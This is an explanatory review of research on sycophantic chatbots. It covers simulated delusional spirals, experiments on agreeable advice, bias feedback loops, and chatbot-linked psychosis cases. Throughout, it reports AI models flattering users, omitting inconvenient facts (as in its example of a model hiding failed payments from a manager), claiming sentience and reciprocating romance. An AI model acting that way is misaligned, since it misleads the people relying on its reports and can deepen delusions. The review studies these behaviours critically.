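At the firm with falling sales, the model's two figures alone wouldn't persuade a perfect reasoner, since they fit either explanation. The model's omission of the failing payments is more dangerous, because an impartial assistant that had read the spreadsheet would probably have mentioned them. A manager who trusts the assistant to be impartial can reasonably conclude that the spreadsheet showed no such problem.

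### When the user has been warned

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the bot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how sycophantic. This user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and learns about the bot and the question at the same time.

The warning helps a great deal. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50 of simulated users MIT model finds* points out that the chart axis runs to 60% for naive users but only to 1.5% for warned users. In Konigsberg's version, fewer than 0.2% of warned users were deluded at the end of the conversation, whatever the value of π. The original paper stresses that spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. But with 10,000 conversations per setting, even a very small difference can be statistically significant, and here the rate itself is below 1.5%.

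The rate falls again once π reaches 0.6. An undecided user voices each opinion about half the time, so an impartial bot's report should match the opinion about half the time too. A bot that always flatters, and is free to invent, matches it every time. Ten matches in a row would happen in only about one in 1,000 conversations with an impartial bot, so the user soon realizes the bot is flattering them and ignores its reports. Their belief stays near 50%, so they avoid the falsehood but also learn nothing.

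A bot with π = 0.3 matches an undecided user's opinion about 65% of the time, which could be luck. It also gives reports that contradict the user, which make it look honest. The user therefore keeps giving its reports some weight, and an unlucky run of them can occasionally raise the user's confidence in a false claim to 99%.

When the bot was truthful and the user was warned, spirals were still rarer than for naive users. But the rate rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline from π = 0.2. Among warned users, the truthful bot caused more spirals than the bot that could invent things. Chandra and colleagues suspect that its flattery is harder to detect, and the table supports this. Even when the truthful bot always tries to please, it matches an undecided user's opinion only 74% of the time, because sometimes neither of its two facts supports that opinion.

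Chandra and colleagues compare the warned user's position to Bayesian persuasion, a theory the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In their standard example, a judge thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and will convict if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor must report results truthfully but can choose which investigation to run. An investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones leads to a conviction 60% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), even though the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

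However, the judge's beliefs stay accurate on average. Half of the people convicted are guilty, as the judge thinks. The comparison therefore shows that a biased source can still change people's decisions when they know about the bias, but not that it leaves them with false beliefs. The warned user is worse off than the judge, because they have to guess how biased the source is.

A model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* builds on the same kind of accuracy. Two users lean in opposite directions, and an AI adds an amount β of flattery to each one's advice. Rational users don't know β, but they know its average and subtract it. If they subtract β̂, the gap between their beliefs changes by

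w × [2(β − β̂) − Δμ],

where w is the weight they give the advice and Δμ is the gap they started with. When their guess is right on average, the first term averages zero and advice brings the two users closer together. Users who underestimate the flattery converge less. They move apart only if they underestimate it by more than half the original gap.

That result can be consistent with Chandra and colleagues' because the two models measure different things. Theirs counts rare disasters, while the other tracks average beliefs, and a disaster in 1% of conversations barely changes an average. To argue that even their small rates matter, Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." This is a fair reason to care about small rates, but the simulated rates can't be used to estimate how many people spiral, because they depend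 on made-up settings.

### Changing the assumptions

The user's starting belief and the threshold matter less than some of the other settings. A user who starts out 80% sure of the truth needs 15 net reports, instead of 12, to become 99% sure of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues found that a more accurate starting belief or a stricter threshold lowered all the rates but didn't change which bots and users fared worse.

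A yes-or-no question makes the user's task unusually easy because any evidence against the falsehood is evidence for the truth. But correct updating can't lead a user to an explanation they haven't considered. The firm's manager had never thought of the checkout, so after seeing evidence against the price rise, they might have blamed a competitor's discount or the weather instead.

The simulated user receives no outside evidence, so the simulation probably overstates how much agreement misleads people. Weak evidence wouldn't help much, since each impartial fact moves the user towards the truth by only 0.2 of a report on average (0.6 − 0.4), and it would take five to offset one flattering answer. But a single fact that is 130 times more likely if the user's belief is false than if it is true would cancel all 12 net reports from a conversation. A payment log full of failed transactions could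 well be that strong.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) analyses this with equations from physics. In the simplest case, the user's scepticism pulls their belief back towards neutral with strength 2r, while flattery pushes it away with strength a, which combines how much the bot echoes the user and how much the user enjoys it. If a is greater than 2r, the belief settles at one of two extremes. Strong enough evidence can then dislodge a false belief. But in this model the evidence comes through the bot's own searches, and if the bot picks sources to suit the user, the evidence adds to the flattery. The paper is pure theory with hand-picked values, so it can't establish how strong the evidence would have to be for a real person.

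**The sycophancy rate** is even harder to estimate. Chandra and colleagues mention 50% to 70% as a rough guide to real models, based on *SycEval*, which Fanous and colleagues published in 2025. In its tests, a simulated user objected to a model's answers to medical and mathematical questions. Batista and Griffiths report that the models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. Most of the other sycophantic cases were changes to a right answer, which would be unlikely to delude anyone.

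That suggests a lower π, but the tests could miss some sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) criticises researchers for reducing sycophancy to a visible change of position under challenge. The firm's model agreed from the start, so it had no position to change. The rate also varies between models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) cites SpiralBench, a test using 20-turn conversations with a simulated user, in which GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. A single π therefore can't describe all of today's chatbots, especially if it was measured on models from early 2025.

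The rate is also unlikely to stay fixed, because it may depend on what users do. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) describes a company that wants its model to look as reliable as advertised to users who can't tell how reliable it is in their field. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best with a model that exaggerates, pushing its answers away from what users believe. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often, its best policy is sycophantic for at least some answers. A habit most people would call sensible can therefore encourage sycophancy. For example, if a manager would open the spreadsheet only after hearing that the checkout was broken, the company has a reason to make its model say the prices are at fault.

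The users are simulated, and they all want the truth. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, point out that someone who is investigating a suspicion and someone who wants it confirmed may both start with "I think my neighbor is watching me." They reused Chandra and colleagues' simulation to test software that detects when a user's doubt is disappearing and moves their belief back towards 50%. The share of users who became more than 90% certain fell from 53.6% to 16.6%, and to 9.0% when the software could also restore an earlier, less certain belief.

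Software can edit a user's beliefs only in a simulation, so a real product would have to persuade the user instead. Another version reduced the spirals to zero by keeping every simulated user's belief near 50%, so a low spiral rate is a poor target by itself. Beaumaster and Schrater also replaced the artificial bot with GPT-4o, and every simulated user spiralled when the software wasn't used. But they had configured GPT-4o to be highly sycophantic, so this result is weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

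Nobody has measured how often this happens to real people. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* names that and the reliance on an idealised user as the biggest gaps. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) provides some evidence for the mechanism. It found that real chat logs fitted a model in which the user and chatbot influence each other better than one in which influence runs in only one direction. But those logs came from people who had already become deluded.

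### Passing the belief on

Konigsberg extended the simulation to people who, like the firm's sales director, never spoke to the model. Each user talked for ten rounds with a listener who took them for an ordinary honest source. When the user had first spent 50 rounds with a fully sycophantic bot, the listener's belief in the truth ended up 11.4 percentage points lower than when the bot had been impartial. Restricting the bot to true facts removed about 85% of this effect.

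Warning users hardly reduced their effect on listeners. At π = 0.8, warned users lowered their listeners' belief in the truth by 9.4 points, compared with 9.8 for naive users, although almost none of the warned users were deluded themselves. Konigsberg argues that warned users sound moderate, so listeners don't think to discount what they say, but the listeners in this simulation never discount anyone.

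A simpler explanation is that much of what Konigsberg calls contagion is missing knowledge, which leaves the listener poorly informed but not necessarily believing something false. The comparison is with users who spent 50 rounds with an impartial bot and mostly learned the truth. A warned user who has stopped trusting the bot is still near 50% and has little truth to pass on. A director would be much better off hearing "I couldn't find out why sales fell" than reading a confident memo about prices, even if neither mentions the checkout.

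### Are misled users careless?

Simulations by Chandra and colleagues support the claim that delusional spirals can happen without lazy or irrational thinking. This is narrower than their conclusion that spirals are not a sign of such thinking. Somebody who ends up certain of a falsehood may have handled every piece of evidence correctly, so the false belief alone doesn't prove that they were careless. It doesn't prove that they reasoned well either, because the simulations include no careless users for comparison.

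They also argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, real people must be more so, but this doesn't follow. A stubborn person who ignores everything the bot says will never reach 99%, though they won't learn anything from it either. Some users get bored, distrust machines or ask a colleague. Others are more easily swayed than the ideal reasoner, and knowing about flattery doesn't always protect them. Eugene Torres, an accountant whose case is one of those behind the paper, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He suspected his chatbot of sycophancy, but his delusions kept getting worse.

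The naive user does make one mistake, which is to treat the bot as impartial. The warned users' results show that most of the harm in the simulations depends on this mistake. Whether it is careless depends on what the user could have noticed, and a single conversation may not show whether the model's agreement is flattery or its actual assessment. Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting several separate conversations, expressing a slight leaning in each, to see whether the bot supplies conflicting evidence. If the manager had opened a second chat by blaming the checkout and the model had agreed with that too, the manager would have known that its agreement was very weak evidence.

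## How much do agreeable models change what people believe?

A simulated user can become certain of a falsehood after a hundred rounds with a flattering bot, but real people usually chat for a few minutes and bring their own opinions and doubts. An agreeable model could give them a new belief, strengthen one they already held, or keep them from noticing that belief is wrong. Each effect requires a different comparison to test. To show that a belief grew stronger, experimenters have to measure it before the chat or compare the result with people who had no chat. To show that a model prevented a correction, they have to show that people with better information would have changed their minds.

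### Wason's puzzle with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online for a new version of Wason's puzzle. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. An AI agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the triples, whereas Wason's students had written their own. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, wrote down their guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The agent then showed them another triple, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The median participant took 5.4 minutes.

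The agent's triples fitted the real rule, so it gave nobody false information. The groups differed in how it chose them:

| How the agent chose triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
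| However it liked (the default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, the agent had instructions to praise the participant's thinking but none about choosing triples, and 11.8% found the rule.

Someone who guesses "going up by twos" has to reconsider after seeing 18-4-10, but not after seeing 8-10-12. People who used the default chatbot, which had no instructions to confirm their guesses, did about as badly as those whose agent was instructed to do so.

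The data don't support a stronger claim than "about as badly". The difference between those two groups was not significant for discovery or confidence, which doesn't prove that they were the same. Batista and Griffiths therefore ran an equivalence test, but its margin for discovery was 11.9 percentage points either way, wider than the 8.2-point gap between the default and contradicting agents, which they count as a real difference. Even that gap was significant only on the one-sided test they had planned in advance. The gap in discovery between the confirming and contradicting agents could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

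The evidence for a difference between random triples and the default chatbot is much stronger. The gap in discovery was 23.6 points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0). Uneven dropout is a concern, since 16.1% of the random group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group, and people who felt lost may have been more likely to leave. But dropout can't account for the random group's drop in confidence, because the average would still have fallen by about 48 points if every missing person's confidence had stayed the same.

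Random triples helped more than triples chosen to contradict the user's guess, probably because a contradicting triple can still suggest another rule that is too narrow. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "going up by twos" but still goes up in equal steps. A random triple can rule out several wrong ideas at once. Similarly, a model that listed everything that changed that week would have helped the firm's manager more than one that argued against the price rise on principle.

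The experiment had no group that worked without an AI, so it can't show that the default chatbot left people worse off than working alone. Confidence among the default chatbot's users rose by only 5.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 22.7. They differed from the random group mainly because that group lost confidence. This is good evidence that a chatbot's choice of examples can keep people from correcting a mistake, but only slight evidence that it makes them more confident. The puzzle was also abstract, and participants had no reason to care about the answer.

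### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied opinions that people already held on subjects such as gun rights and abortion. According to Tech Policy Press' *what research says about ai sycophancy*, participants first rated how much they supported gun control, for example, and how certain they were. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to validate their beliefs, or one instructed to challenge them.

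Brief conversations with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the challenging one had the opposite effect. People who talked to the validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

Rathje and colleagues then separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation in agreeable chatbots. The one-sided facts changed people's attitudes and certainty, while the validation made the chat enjoyable. Removing the compliments but leaving the selective facts would therefore make a chatbot less pleasant without much reducing its influence. The firm's model gave the manager selective facts without any compliments.

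According to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Rathje and colleagues found that standard models, the kind most people use, had no effect on attitudes toward the four political issues they studied. The validating and challenging versions shifted attitudes only some of the time. Batista and Griffiths, by contrast, found that the default chatbot was as unhelpful as any. The difference in subject matter may explain the difference in results. Most adults have heard the arguments about guns many times, whereas the people solving the puzzle had no source of evidence except the chatbot. The manager's question about sales is closer to the puzzle, though the manager could also have checked the spreadsheet.

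### Quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four situations from a Reddit forum whose members vote on whether the writer of a post was in the wrong. In one situation, a man tells relatives at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, and the news reaches his sister-in-law, who had a miscarriage three weeks before. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all four situations, but GPT-4o had disagreed. Participants read a reply that agreed with either the forum or GPT-4o. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn live chat.

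Afterwards they rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table gives the average for people who got agreement minus the average for people who got disapproval:

| Experiment | People | In the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
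| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chats, the most realistic of the three tests, but a full point is still a large shift for eight turns of conversation. Some of the effect also appeared in letters people wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those whose model had disapproved, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose model had agreed.

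It is harder to say which group's views changed. In the live chats, the disapproving bot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants gave these ratings only after the chat, so agreement may have made people feel more in the right, disapproval may have made them feel less so, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, because people often took replies meant to be neutral as agreement. They also chose real conflicts in which either party might have a case, so nobody can say that the people who felt in the right were mistaken.

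In the earlier version of the paper, posted under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the agreeable bot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the disapproving bot did so far more often. This fits the idea that agreeable models influence people by leaving things out. An angry user who hears nothing about the other side is in much the same position as a manager who hears nothing about the checkout.

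Cheng and colleagues also tested how often models take the user's side without instructions. Their headline figure, that 11 models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed what the user had done or planned in 39% of the answers that took a clear position. The models' rates, listed individually in the 2025 version, range from 77% to 94% and average about 87%. That average is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it.

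The 49 appears to be an average of this gap and the results of two other tests. In one, models sided with the writer in 51% of forum posts where the voters had not. The human figure was zero because the test used only such posts. In the other, models endorsed 47% of harmful or dishonest actions, and the paper gives no human figure for comparison.

All these advice rates exclude answers that took no explicit position, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's answers and about two-thirds of the human ones. With those answers included, GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user in 19% of its answers, compared with 12% for people. Two of the 11 models endorsed users about as rarely as people did. So models take the user's side more often than human advisers, but "49% more" is a poor summary of the difference. The tests date from March to August 2025, and several of the models, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash,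 were already old.

### Compared with no chat at all

The largest experiment to include a group that didn't use a chatbot found that agreeable advice usually moved people away from their first inclination. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports on 1,500 people who each made ten decisions from a set of 30. The tasks included forecasting the stock market, dividing an investment and deciding how much money to give another participant. People read each task and said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or first talked to a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

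The ordinary chatbot made 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. At a marginal level of significance (p < 0.10), the two sides moved closer in ten of the 30 tasks and further apart in only one, and that one is no more than would be expected by chance.

Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect, so people did respond to the extra flattery. But they were still not significantly further apart than people who had no chat. Of the 249 specialist researchers who predicted the result for these tasks, 82.3% had expected the chatbot to push people apart.

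The best explanation is that a biased adviser can still tell people things they hadn't considered. If a chatbot makes 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, about three in every eight arguments still go against it. Convergence was larger in conversations where a greater share of the chatbot's arguments opposed the user's leaning, or where it stated more objective facts. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot were also more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. They grew more confident in their decisions too, so a rise in confidence after a chat isn't necessarily a sign of harm.

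But convergence doesn't always mean improvement. The question of how much money to give a stranger has no correct answer, and two groups could converge because the chatbot nudged both towards its own preference. The participants had also just read a full description of each task, and many of them probably had no firm opinion about it. A small number of conversations could also have gone badly without much effect on an average over 10,000. The manager's answer, with two arguments for the price rise and none against, was much more lopsided than the typical one in this experiment.

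### When the AI has a bias of its own

An AI doesn't have to agree with people to make them more biased. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran a series of experiments with 1,401 people in total. The main one used groups of 50 and had three stages:

1. Fifty people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time.
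2. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers. When it judged new sets, it answered "more sad" 65.3% of the time.
3. Fifty new people did the task alone, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Then, for 300 more sets, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer, and could change theirs.

People gave a first answer to each set before seeing the network's answer. These first answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first 50 sets and 61.4% of the time in the last 50. People had learned the network's bias and were applying it even before they saw its answer.

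The network exaggerated the original bias because the human answers were noisy. If labels are random except that 53% of them are "sad", a network trained to match them does best by answering "sad" every time. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on such labels, it did answer "sad" every time. When they used accurate labels with the same small bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

Glickman and Sharot also ran the chain with people in place of the network. People who had studied the first group's answers said "more sad" 54.8% of the time when they judged new sets. A further group saw those people's answers, and its bias didn't change significantly. This comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of the partner being a network, because the human partners passed on a much weaker bias. So Glickman and Sharot swapped the labels, telling some people that the network's answers came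 from a person and others that the human answers came from an AI. Both groups became more biased over time, reaching about 55% "more sad" in the last 50 sets. Both the partner's answers and what people believed the partner was therefore mattered.

The belief had a particularly strong effect on how often people gave way when their partner disagreed:

| Source of the answers | Told it was a person | Told it was an AI |
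|---|---|---|
| People | 11.3% | 31.8% |
| The network | 16.8% | 32.7% |

People deferred to the same human answers nearly three times as often when the answers were labeled as coming from an AI. This is automation bias. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. The results may well differ because people assume a machine is better than they are at averaging 12 faces in half a second, but not at judging a family quarrel.

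Glickman and Sharot's network was not sycophantic, because it had no information about what each person thought and pushed everyone in the same direction. It is the clearest case of an AI creating a bias, since people started out almost perfectly balanced. The bias passed from one group of people to another through training, so it also resembles the slow loop behind the GPT-4o update more than the loop inside a conversation.

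In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, with help from an algorithm that was accurate, noisy or too high by about 25 points. Fifty people who worked only with the biased algorithm came to overestimate by about 5 points, a fifth of the algorithm's error. Another 120 people worked with all three algorithms and then said how much each had influenced them. They thought the accurate one had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. If people can't tell in the moment that a biased source is changing their judgement, the manager probably couldn't say a month later how much the model contributed.

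*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring how much an AI strengthens a bias that people already have. In four experiments, 782 participants looked at photographs of strangers and chose character traits that fitted their first impressions. Each trait had a score for how strongly people associate it with men or with women. Participants first judged 24 faces alone, and their choices already leaned towards stereotypical traits. For the next 24, they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI, but that the experimenters had prepared in advance.

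Recommendations that matched the stereotypes increased the bias, and recommendations that went against them reversed it. In the second experiment, with 191 people, participants' choices showed 46% of the bias in the stereotypical recommendations but only 29% of the bias in the opposite ones. Allan and colleagues conclude that advice spreads better when it reinforces a stereotype. Part of the gap may reflect the bias participants started with, which this measure doesn't subtract. But participants also followed recommendations about men less often when these went against the stereotype, although this made no difference for recommendations about women.

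Participants made these choices with the recommended traits highlighted on the screen, so they may have followed the advice without changing their view of anyone. Glickman and Sharot's participants, by contrast, carried the bias into answers they gave before seeing any advice. The experiments also show that people will quite readily follow an AI against their own inclination, which is the reverse of the usual concern about sycophancy. The manager might well have believed a model that mentioned the failing payments.

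### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more, and in the live chats they were about 13% more willing to use it again. These preferences would encourage developers to keep their models agreeable even if agreement harms users.

More sycophancy isn't always more popular, however. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that people rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. Their choice could affect which chatbot they got later in the experiment. These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared agreement with outright disapproval rather than with even more agreement. People seem to enjoy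 agreement up to a point, which ordinary chatbots may already have reached.

Many people don't recognise when an adviser is agreeable, which makes liking one more harmful. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, 7% of people who talked to the agreeable bot and 8% of those who talked to the disapproving one spontaneously described their bot as objective or unbiased, even though both bots had been instructed before the chat to take a side. An adviser's agreement also had a stronger effect on people who saw it as more objective.

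People who take agreement as a sign of fairness will probably give it more weight, which counts against the theory that users can protect themselves by discounting flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* provides some evidence for the theory. After a chat, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than people who used it less, as one would expect if experience teaches users to discount flattery. But nobody assigned them to be frequent users, so they may have differed in other ways.

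### How long the effects last, and for whom

All of these experiments measured people during a session or straight after it. Glickman and Sharot found that participants carried the network's bias from one set of faces to the next, but they did not retest anyone a day later, and they list how long the effect lasts as an open question. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they intended to make amends, not whether they did. An effect that wears off overnight would still matter to a manager who writes a memo that afternoon, but it would matter less to someone who returns to the question over several weeks and talks to other people in between.

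None of these experiments tested professionals on cases from their own work. Expertise could help, since a doctor or an analyst has other evidence to weigh against the model's answer. It could also do harm if experts form a first impression quickly and the model confirms it. The common measure of automation bias can't show which happens, because it leaves out anyone who was wrong from the start. A suitable test would use cases where the right diagnosis was known. Clinicians would record a first diagnosis, then receive agreement, disagreement or no advice at random.

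### What weakened the effects

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, neither telling people that an AI wrote the advice nor making its tone more machine-like helped. Random triples did help in Batista and Griffiths' work, as did broader answers in Leung and Urminsky's. In both cases, people saw evidence that had not been chosen based on their own guess.

Changing the AI's bias also works, but someone has to know the direction of the bias. Glickman and Sharot's accurate algorithm reduced people's average error in judging the dots from 15.0 to 13.5 points, in estimates they made before seeing its answer. In Allan and colleagues' later experiments, GPT-3.5 turned the traits into short written descriptions of each person. Advice against the stereotypes was more effective in this form than as bare recommendations, so a model that has to contradict a user may be more effective if it describes the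 case instead of giving only a conclusion.

The way a chatbot disagrees seems to matter too. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments in which 1,035 American adults discussed their most deeply held political positions with a chatbot that challenged them. One version was blunt, a second hedged and acknowledged the other view, and a third did the same but also paraphrased what people said and asked them questions. People who talked to the third version became less extreme and less hostile to their opponents. This doesn't show that they became more accurate, since a less extreme opinion can be further from the truth.

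Yazan (2026) gave people both a chatbot and web search, and many still relied on the chatbot. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and hardly on the answer itself. A warm conversational style indirectly made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. This is a reason not to dismiss tone because of Cheng and colleagues' result. People who consulted another AI source were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not.

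This was a correlation, and careful people may have been more likely to ask a second AI. A second AI would be much more likely to find the checkout column if the manager gave it the spreadsheet without the memo and asked what had changed.

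## Who drives the error in long conversations?

The experiments on agreeable models lasted minutes, but some people have talked to a chatbot for months and come to believe that it was conscious or that they had made a great scientific discovery with its help. Psychiatrists have two rival explanations for these cases, which differ in how much they attribute to the chatbot.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that the user and the chatbot amplify each other's beliefs. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In this account, a user's suspicion grows through the same kind of feedback loop as the manager's guess about prices. People with psychosis may be at particular risk because they tend to reach firm conclusions on little evidence. Isolated people may also be at risk because they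 have fewer friends to contradict them.

The other explanation is that the person would probably have become deluded anyway, and the chatbot only affected what the delusion was about. Delusions have long involved the technology of their time, and chatbots may be the latest example. In 1919 Viktor Tausk described the delusion of an "influencing machine" with invisible wires running to the patient's bed, and later patients had delusions about radio and television.

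*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whose history gives some support to both accounts. Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had depression, anxiety and ADHD but had never had a psychotic episode. She was short of sleep after a long spell on call and was taking a prescribed stimulant when she asked GPT-4o to help her find a digital version of her brother, who had died three years earlier. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him, but it also listed traces he had left online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him.

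The patient recovered on antipsychotic medication. Three months later, after her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she lost sleep while travelling and the delusion returned. The chatbot, now running GPT-5, had done little to encourage it. Pierre and colleagues take this second episode as support for the view that the chatbot's role might be "more coincidental than causal". But they conclude from the logs of the first episode that the chatbot clearly helped the delusion to form. The second episode can't settle the chatbot's role, because she had first developed the returning belief while talking to it.

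Hospital records suggest that chatbots worsen an illness more often than they start one. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at an American medical centre. They judged from clinicians' notes that using a chatbot had made psychotic symptoms worse in 28 patients. Chatbot use seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and to have set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only 3. Yet 17 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, so many may have been in the early stages of an illness when the chatbot began to agree with them. The notes can't show how those illnesses would have developed without the chatbot. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a review of the subject, describes the causal link as not yet established.

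Dohnány and colleagues tested their account only on simulated users. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a chatbot, and another played an employee whose team had gone to lunch without them. In 300 conversations, paranoia in either one's message predicted more paranoia in the other's next message. Because no people took part, the result is weak evidence about how people behave. They also call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

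### Nineteen chat logs

Real conversations provide better evidence. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. These people came through a survey, a support group called the Human Line Project and, in a few cases, referrals from journalists. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Two people account for nearly half of all messages.

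Some of the delusions seem to have begun with an error the user introduced, and others with an error the chatbot introduced. One user came to believe they could see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly, and decided to notify space agencies. Another pasted in a large amount of text about AI consciousness. A third was writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character the chatbot was playing. A fourth presented articles and other people's accounts as evidence against the chatbot's claims of sentience, and the chatbot dismissed this evidence.

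Moore and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, search the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour. All 19 users wrote as if the chatbot were sentient, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed to be sentient or to have feelings. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same stage.

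The reliability of these labels varies widely. To check them, three people read 20 messages for each behaviour. The majority agreed with Gemini on 13 of the 14 messages it had flagged as claims of sentience, but on only 4 of the 13 it had flagged as attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas. The estimate that 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed such significance is therefore probably much too high. The same problem affects the estimate that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, because it counts these messages. It also counts messages that merely summarised what the user had said.

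Counting behaviours also can't show whether the user or the model was leading, because in a conversation that is already romantic, each party's romantic messages will follow the other's, whoever started it.

### Four pathways of influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion*, by Ashish Mehta and colleagues, uses the order of messages in the same logs to separate the user's influence from the chatbot's. Each message is labelled only for whether it endorses a delusion, meaning that the writer appears to believe something impossible or highly implausible and is not joking, speculating or telling a story. Users endorsed delusions in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs.

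A delusional message can make later ones more likely in four ways:

- **User to chatbot:** the chatbot takes up what the user has said.
- **Chatbot to user:** the user takes up what the chatbot has said.
- **User to user:** the user sticks to what they said before.
- **Chatbot to chatbot:** the chatbot stays consistent with its own earlier messages.

For each pathway, the statistical model keeps a running total of influence, z. A delusional message adds 1 to the total, which then shrinks by a fixed proportion with each turn. A turn here means one message from the party under influence:

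z now = e^(−λ) × (z before + new delusional messages)

The decay rate λ determines the half-life, which is the number of turns it takes for half of the influence to disappear. Two of the totals then set the odds that the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion:

log-odds = α + β₁ × z(user to chatbot) + β₂ × z(chatbot to chatbot)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 0.69 to them doubles the odds. The constant α gives the starting rate, before anyone has endorsed a delusion, and each β gives the strength of a pathway. A matching equation covers the user's messages. All the totals reset to zero when a new conversation starts.

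Mehta and colleagues then tested the idea that chatbots only echo their users. They removed the pathway from chatbot to user and fitted the model again. The full, two-way model fitted much better (χ² = 2988, with 3 degrees of freedom). If the chatbot's messages did not help predict what the user would write next, the three extra parameters would typically have produced a χ² of about 3.

The test is strong evidence that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's, but it is a poor guide to how much they help, because with 180,921 user messages even a weak effect can produce an enormous χ². On average, the two-way model gave what the user actually did a probability less than 1% higher, in relative terms, than the one-way model did.

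### How strong each influence was

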